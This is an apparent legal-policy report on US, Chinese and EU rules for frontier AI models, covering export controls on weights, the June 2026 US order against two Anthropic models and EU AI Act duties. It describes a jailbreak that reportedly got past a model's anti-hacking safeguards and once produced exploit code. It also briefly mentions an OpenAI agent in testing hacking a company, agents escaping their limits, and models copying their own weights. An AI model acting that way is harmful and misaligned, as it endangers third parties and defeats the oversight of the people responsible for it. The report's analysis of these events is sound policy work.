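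Other conditions addressed slow leaks over the network. The developer had to store the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, users could access it only through a narrow interface built for a specific purpose, such as answering questions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that sent 100 characters a second to each of 1,000 users would exceed that rate.

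The rule placed no new restrictions on remote access to a model, so the developer's service in Germany could have continued as before. The deemed-export requirement also did not apply to permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so a Chinese engineer on the developer's permanent staff in California could have worked with the weights without a licence under 4E091.

### Weights trained abroad

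A foreign direct product rule extended the control to models made outside the United States. It treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. Weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if a developer trained them on chips that were also subject to the EAR and advanced enough to be on the US control list.

A French company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Paris could have kept the weights in France under the licence exception. To sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, it would have needed a licence from BIS, which would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Further training on chips outside US control would not have removed the licence requirement.

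BIS also considered it a red flag if an American cloud company helped a customer from an unlisted country train such a model, because the customer might later export the weights without a licence. The cloud company had to ask about the customer's plans.

### Chip quotas

The rest of the rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers in the 18 partner countries could get chips fairly easily, while Macau and the arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The 2,000 H200s in the invented case would have used 4% of Malaysia's quota.

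Data-centre operators that passed a security review could buy chips outside the national quotas, subject to their own limits. BIS set the limits for operators approved country by country so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The largest approved operators could build in many countries, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

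### When the control ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement is often described as a repeal, but it did not itself repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) notes that BIS did not specifically address the controls on weights.

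The entry stayed in the regulations after the announcement because repealing it required a separate rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) listed as still to be made. That rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also introduced the current controls on chips and data centres. Holland & Knight confirm that it removed entry 4E091, along with the licence exception and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The entry was on the control list for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it.

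This matters for the copy of the weights in Ireland, because the answer depends on when the developer sent it.

| Date of transfer | Position under the rule | Did the developer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | The entry existed, but exporters did not yet have to comply | No |
| 15 May 2025 to 14 January 2026 | The licence exception was available, and the storage conditions were not yet compulsory | No |
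| 15 January to 18 November 2026 | The exception required compliant storage | Only if the Irish data centre fell short, and BIS had said it would not enforce this |
| From 19 November 2026 | No entry describes the weights | No |

The developer would not have needed a licence in 2025 and does not need one today. The risk was greatest for most of 2026, when a developer with an ordinary data centre would have relied on BIS's promise not to enforce a rule that was still in the regulations.

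### What still applies to weights

Unpublished weights are now EAR99, so only the general controls apply: embargoes such as those on Iran and North Korea, Entity List restrictions that cover all items, and the part 744 rules on weapons and military intelligence.

These rules leave a large gap. The developer could apparently sell a copy of the weights without a licence to a private company in Shanghai, provided the company was on no restricted list and planned no forbidden use. Selling the same company a single H200 chip would require a licence. BIS could stop the sale of the weights with an "is informed" letter, the method it used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, but only if it learned of the sale in time.

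### Should weights be on the list?

Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, so only the rule's security conditions could have hindered theft, and those did not cover weights that stayed in the United States. The developer in the invented case would have had to guard its Irish copy around the clock, but the rule would not have required it to protect the original. Defenders of the rule can reply that BIS regulates exports and has no general power over domestic storage, and that it makes sense to secure the copies BIS can reach.

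A threshold based on training compute also becomes outdated. If better methods halved the operations needed every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027, and the entry would no longer cover it. As developers built larger models, more would exceed the threshold, and many of those would be unremarkable by then. BIS could have revised the figure, and it promised to consider better measures of capability.

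Open-weight models weaken the case further. Chinese start-ups made significant progress towards catching up with the American leaders in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The second exclusion allowed for this by raising the threshold as open models improved. However, it relied on an average of common benchmarks, so it would have exempted a closed model that scored below the best open one overall but was much better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

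Critics also warned that strict American rules could send foreign customers to competitors. This is a stronger objection to the chip quotas than to the control on weights, because foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

The control would have been most useful against deliberate transfers, such as a developer selling its weights to a foreign government. BIS believed that developers kept their best closed weights to themselves, so such sales were probably rare and the control would have prevented little in an ordinary year. It would also have put little burden on developers, except those that wanted to store weights in many countries. One clear advantage of a list entry over a letter is that every company knows the rule before it signs a contract.

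### China's draft restrictions

On 16 October 2026, while the United States was preparing to remove its control on weights, China proposed one of its own. The draft, from its commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an export-control catalogue that dates from 2001. Companies may not export the technologies the catalogue prohibits and need a licence for those it restricts, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*.

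The draft covers model weights, source code, AI agents, chip designs and computing clusters. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. The Straits Times describes world-leading abilities as ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety, but unlike KSL, it presents the data and size conditions as parts of a single restriction. Because the reports differ, a company with a model close to these thresholds has reason to read the Chinese text.

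Unlike the American test, the size test does not depend on how much text a model is trained on. By the 6ND formula, a model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would pass 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. If it were trained on fewer, the Chinese draft would cover it but 4E091 would not. The top-ten test would stay up to date without revision, but a company could gain or lose the right to export freely because of what its competitors released.

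Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese developer that wanted to run a copy in Ireland would need a licence, but approval could be automatic if it owned the servers. The draft does not cover open-source technology or published research, and exports involving open-source AI could also qualify for automatic licences. The commerce ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

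One part of the rules has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the transactions that require registration, such as selling a technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign company, or transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this kind of interim registration and thinks the government wants the data before it decides what to license.

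The public had until 15 November to comment, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Two days later, the journalists Ding and Anderson still described the restrictions as a draft. They reported that Tencent and Moonshot had already reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba may have withheld them for commercial reasons, since the draft would not stop a company from publishing its weights.

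## The June 2026 US order against two deployed models

Until June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had made commitments about these models and future ones.

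Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

### Three letters

The first letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required an individual licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order took effect immediately because it was an "is informed" letter.

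The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a German student in Boston or a French engineer at Anthropic, unless they were permanent residents. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough to comply. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

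On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

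The third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter, report for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

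### Two accounts of the bypass

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined.

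Anthropic described something much less serious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening as the order. The company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that the only vulnerabilities found were minor and already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

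By 30 June Anthropic had examined the Amazon researchers' report behind the order. The company now acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. However, every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also find the same vulnerabilities.

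If those tests are right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for this work. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They cannot show what a determined attacker might have obtained with more time.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A published comparison of Fable 5 with its competitors would do more to settle the argument than either side's description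 of the jailbreak.

The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's customers therefore get more refusals, with very little extra security if the company was right about the jailbreak. If the government was right, the company could have started on the fix when officials first asked.

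### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with such a user. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis.

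The requirement's coverage of Canada and Germany is harder to explain. The government could argue that the section also covers diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a China-only rule by opening an account through a front company in Frankfurt. That argument would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online service. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

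The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It has no comparable limit on destinations, but section 4817 also sets out the interagency and public-comment procedure for identifying these technologies. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that procedure. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), contains twelve questions.

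Kessler later confirmed that there was no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not require one. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the models became an "emerging technology" under section 4817, unless "interim" means the government can impose the control first and complete the procedure afterwards.

Both provisions also require something that BIS can control. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the EAR definition says "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say what item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The EAR definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of chatbots. BIS could not easily rely on the control-list entry for model weights either, because it had promised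 not to enforce that entry.

### Is remote access an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, a company needs a licence only to export it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| Possible export | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the files, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
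| Dangerous answers | Foreign customers who receive controlled information | Lutnick's letter restricted whole models |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign customer | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

The government has a strong case on the weights, but relying on it could be counterproductive. Anthropic's foreign employees include researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards. The first letter barred these employees from the models unless they had a licence, but Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

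The government's argument depends on where the customer is. For a customer in Berlin, it would have to show that Anthropic sent the model abroad, although the customer received only text. For a German student in Boston, it would have to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

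BIS had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of software.

The government could first reply by pointing to distillation. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities from its answers, access to the model may eventually give away much of what export law is meant to protect. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way.

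Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. A Fable user has even less to work with, because they have no copy of the program. The comparison is a stronger argument for the student in Boston than for the customer in Berlin, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. But distillation is also a weak reason to ban the Berlin customer. It requires an enormous number of questions, so it might justify limiting heavy users, but it cannot easily justify cutting off someone who asks ten questions a day.

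The second reply is that an answer from Fable 5 could itself be controlled technology if it gave a customer unpublished information required to develop a controlled hacking tool. This is the government's best argument about customers, because the customer would certainly have received the answer, which avoids the problem of release.

However, most answers contain no such material. To justify stopping all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak. Harvard Law Review objects that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access. Lutnick also identified no category of answers or any controlled item they would help to produce.

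Anthropic might have argued that Fable was outside the EAR altogether because it was so widely available, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible. This argument seems weaker than the one about release, because Anthropic had let millions of people use the model but had not published the model itself.

Under the existing rules, remote access alone is probably not an export, but a foreign employee's access to the weights can be, as can an answer that contains controlled information.

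Other laws would not have solved the problem. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the models of concern by technical features and list them in the temporary 0Y521 series. Developers could then see whether their models were covered, but BIS would still have to establish that using a model remotely is an export.

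### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company's developers included Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it down. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Among other things, Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic did not join the case.

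Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court therefore never decided whether access to a model is an export, and the next company to challenge such a letter would have to litigate that question from the beginning.

Anthropic won a different case against the government in August, when Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had illegally labelled the company a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. Her ruling does not concern export law, but a company could cite it when claiming that an export order was also retaliation. The company would still need evidence about the Commerce Department's motives. Defense Secretary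 Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, but that does not show why Lutnick issued it.

### The request to OpenAI and later use of the power

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were and called the restriction short-term. No export order against OpenAI is public, and the government needs no legal basis to make a request. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its two best models.

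The president's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with this voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global.

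No second order against a deployed model appears to be public, but BIS sends these orders in private letters, and a smaller company might not announce one. As BIS describes it, the November rule on remote access applies to advanced chips and servers. It does not settle whether a laboratory exports a model when the model answers a foreign customer's question.

In July, two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to create a shutdown power by law, after an OpenAI agent in testing had hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter that questioned the basis for the Anthropic order, so he evidently objected more to how the government had used its power than to the idea of having one.

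### What would happen to the German customers?

In the invented case, the developer can ordinarily sell access in Germany without an export licence. That would change in practice if it received a letter like Anthropic's. Its lawyers might well think the letter was illegal, but the company would almost certainly stop the service before contesting it, because defying it could bring criminal penalties.

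The developer could not keep the service running from its Irish servers, because a letter with the same wording would cover every destination. Even an American customer living in Berlin would probably lose access. The developer could keep serving customers in the United States if it could verify which of them were citizens or permanent residents, but it would have to build the verification system before it received a letter.

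The German firm with the recruitment tool would have no warning and little control over the outcome, because the developer would have to apply for the licence. BIS could take weeks to decide. The firm should therefore have another model ready and know how well its tool works with that model. It could also ask for a contract that lets it stop paying if the US government suspends access.

### Judging the order by its results

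Anthropic disabled the models within hours of the order, whereas a new rule normally takes months. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, considers this speed the strength of the government's position, because officials can prevent an export first and examine the technical evidence later. That makes sense for a hosted model, which its developer can switch back on, but the same order would have no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

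The government also lifted the order after 18 days, far less time than BIS usually takes to process a licence application. But neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known on 12 June that it would be so short. Lutnick had published no test that the company could meet to get its models back.

The members of Congress asked what standards the department had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether officials had checked. These are reasonable questions, especially since Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. Anthropic says US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so testing a model with the government evidently does not protect a developer from such an order.

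Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A common scale would make future decisions easier to predict, but the government would need to check the scores itself because developers benefit from low scores.

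The order was also poorly targeted. It was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, but Americans lost access too, including people who used them to repair software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so the order interrupted outside scrutiny that might have resolved the dispute. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. Allied governments and companies now have a reason to avoid depending on a single American model, and some may turn to Chinese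 models, which a US export order cannot shut down.

In return, the government obtained promises that might otherwise have required legislation. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

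The promises bind only Anthropic. If it breaks them, Lutnick's letter gives the government one clear remedy, which is to restore the licence requirement. Anthropic might comply again to avoid prosecution, but if it went to court, the government would have to defend the claim that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

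## What the EU AI Act requires of frontier models

In June, US officials had to apply export law to two models that customers were already using. The EU AI Act has a chapter for such models, with duties that begin before training and last as long as the model is in use. The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office. Articles are cited here from the text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments.

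### Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The model in the invented case was trained with 3,000 times the threshold amount of computation and can answer questions on almost any subject, so it clearly qualifies.

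A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. Supply includes remote access, downloads and copies on a customer's own servers. The American developer therefore placed its model on the market when it began selling access in Germany, even though the weights stayed in the United States. This is true whether or not remote access is an export, a question US law leaves unsettled. The copy in Ireland would probably not count by itself, because storing a file does not supply it to anyone.

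A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it starts selling.

The German firm does not become the model's provider by building a recruitment tool on it, but it might if it retrained the model heavily. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, and in this case that third is 10^26 operations. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that has been told less by its supplier therefore reaches the threshold with about a thirtieth of the compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold, as does most work to remove a model's safeguards, so this test may miss some of the most dangerous modifications.

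### The 10^25 presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it. The model in the case used 30 times that number.

Developers may choose their own method of estimating training compute, provided they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. This margin doesn't matter for a model estimated at 3 × 10^26 operations, but one estimated at 8 × 10^24 could be just over the 10^25 threshold. Developers must count the operations used to generate unpublished training data, including data they later discarded. They don't have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of another model whose answers they used.

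The last of these omissions matters for distillation. If a competitor trained a small model on the American model's answers using 8 × 10^24 operations, including those needed to produce the answers, the EU presumption would not apply. The repealed US control on weights would also have counted the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the American model. The Commission could still designate the small model if it became aware of it.

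### When to notify the Commission

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model reaches the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission's guidelines tell them to estimate the total compute before they start. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

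If the run in the invented case took ten weeks, it would pass 10^25 on the third day. A developer that already planned to sell the model in Europe should therefore have notified the Commission by about the time training began. The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

The developer may argue in its notice that the model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. An argument that might succeed at 1.2 × 10^25 would be very hard to make at 3 × 10^26, so the developer in the case should assume that all the systemic-risk duties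 apply.

### Documentation, testing and security

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

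Article 55 adds four duties for models that pose systemic risk. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale and use. The Commission expects providers to address risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

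The third duty is to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to another computer. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has used it to cause harm would probably not qualify. The EU might therefore never have received an incident report about the technique that led to the US order against Anthropic's models.

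The fourth duty is to protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Unlike the repealed US rule, it covers the original weights as well as the Irish copy. The Act requires only an "adequate" level of security and does not specify which measures meet that standard.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows it has a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Other companies must explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. Following a harmonised standard would have a stronger effect, because the Commission would then presume compliance.

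The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the version published in 2025, each company must write a framework describing how it will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The company must finalize this framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office a copy within five working days of finalizing it. It may continue with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

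A separate model report describes the particular model, its test results and the reasons for releasing it. The company must give this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later, provided the company sends a shorter version first. Customers could therefore use the model for three weeks before the Office sees the full report.

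Companies must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for evaluators early and found none. The second exception is understandable because the profession is young. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent. But the exception also allows a company to release a model with no outside test.

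The Code defines "without undue delay" as a specific deadline for each type of incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

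The Code's security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The repealed US control on weights had a similar exception.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Its refusal does not exempt it from Articles 53 and 55, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it.

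### No approval before release

No authority or notified body approves a frontier model before it goes on sale in the EU. The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and can release it without waiting for the Commission to answer. Notified bodies have a role only for some high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the Act.

The AI Office can nevertheless learn a lot before release. The developer in the case would have notified it about ten weeks before training ended, and testing would have added more time before release. The guidelines encourage developers to cooperate informally with the Office during training. If the Office became worried, it could ask for documents and try to persuade the developer to delay. But a developer that had met its duties could still release the model the next morning.

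This arrangement avoids holding up every release while officials read the paperwork, but the Office may discover a mistake only once people are using the model. That is tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can change or withdraw, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Powers of the AI Office since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for frontier models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new enforcement powers as significant. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the first of these powers.

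| Power | When the Commission may use it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | To check compliance | Requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risk | None |
| Call for compliance or risk mitigation (Article 93) | For mitigation, after an evaluation raises serious concern | None |
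| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | None |

An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets the procedure for evaluations. It covers how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can defend themselves before a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Law firm CMS reported that under the draft, the Commission could demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. Testers with that access can examine a model more thoroughly than they could by only asking it questions. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

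Under Article 93, the Commission formally requests that a provider mitigate a model's risks or withdraw the model. A large provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so few companies would treat it as optional. The Commission still has to act through the company, and will often hold a formal dialogue with it first. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The US government has no such procedure for the promises Anthropic made to it in June.

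The German firm can also start a case. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report suspected breaches by its developer. If the American developer refused to explain the model's limits, the firm could complain to the Commission without suing its supplier.

### The first information requests

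The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he probably saw the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests.

One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and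 explain how they comply with copyright law.

Arab 48 says the replies from the 30 or so companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Mondaq's version distinguishes the two sets more clearly and fits better with Mätzler's account, in which only providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. If Mondaq is right, most of the letters concerned copyright and training data, and far fewer than 30 companies may have been questioned about catastrophic risks.

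The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, requires the provider to "supply the information requested", so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a journalist's question about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits. He said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies and had not announced any finding that a company had broken the law.

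Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't use its stronger powers. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice". But companies do not yet know how bad a test result must be before the Commission asks them to withdraw a model.

### Models used only inside the developer

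Whether the Act covers a model that its developer never sells depends on what the model does and where.

According to the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if the developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it sells, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. If the American developer used an unreleased model to screen every request from its German customers, it would have to meet the Article 55 duties for that model too, even though no customer used the model directly.

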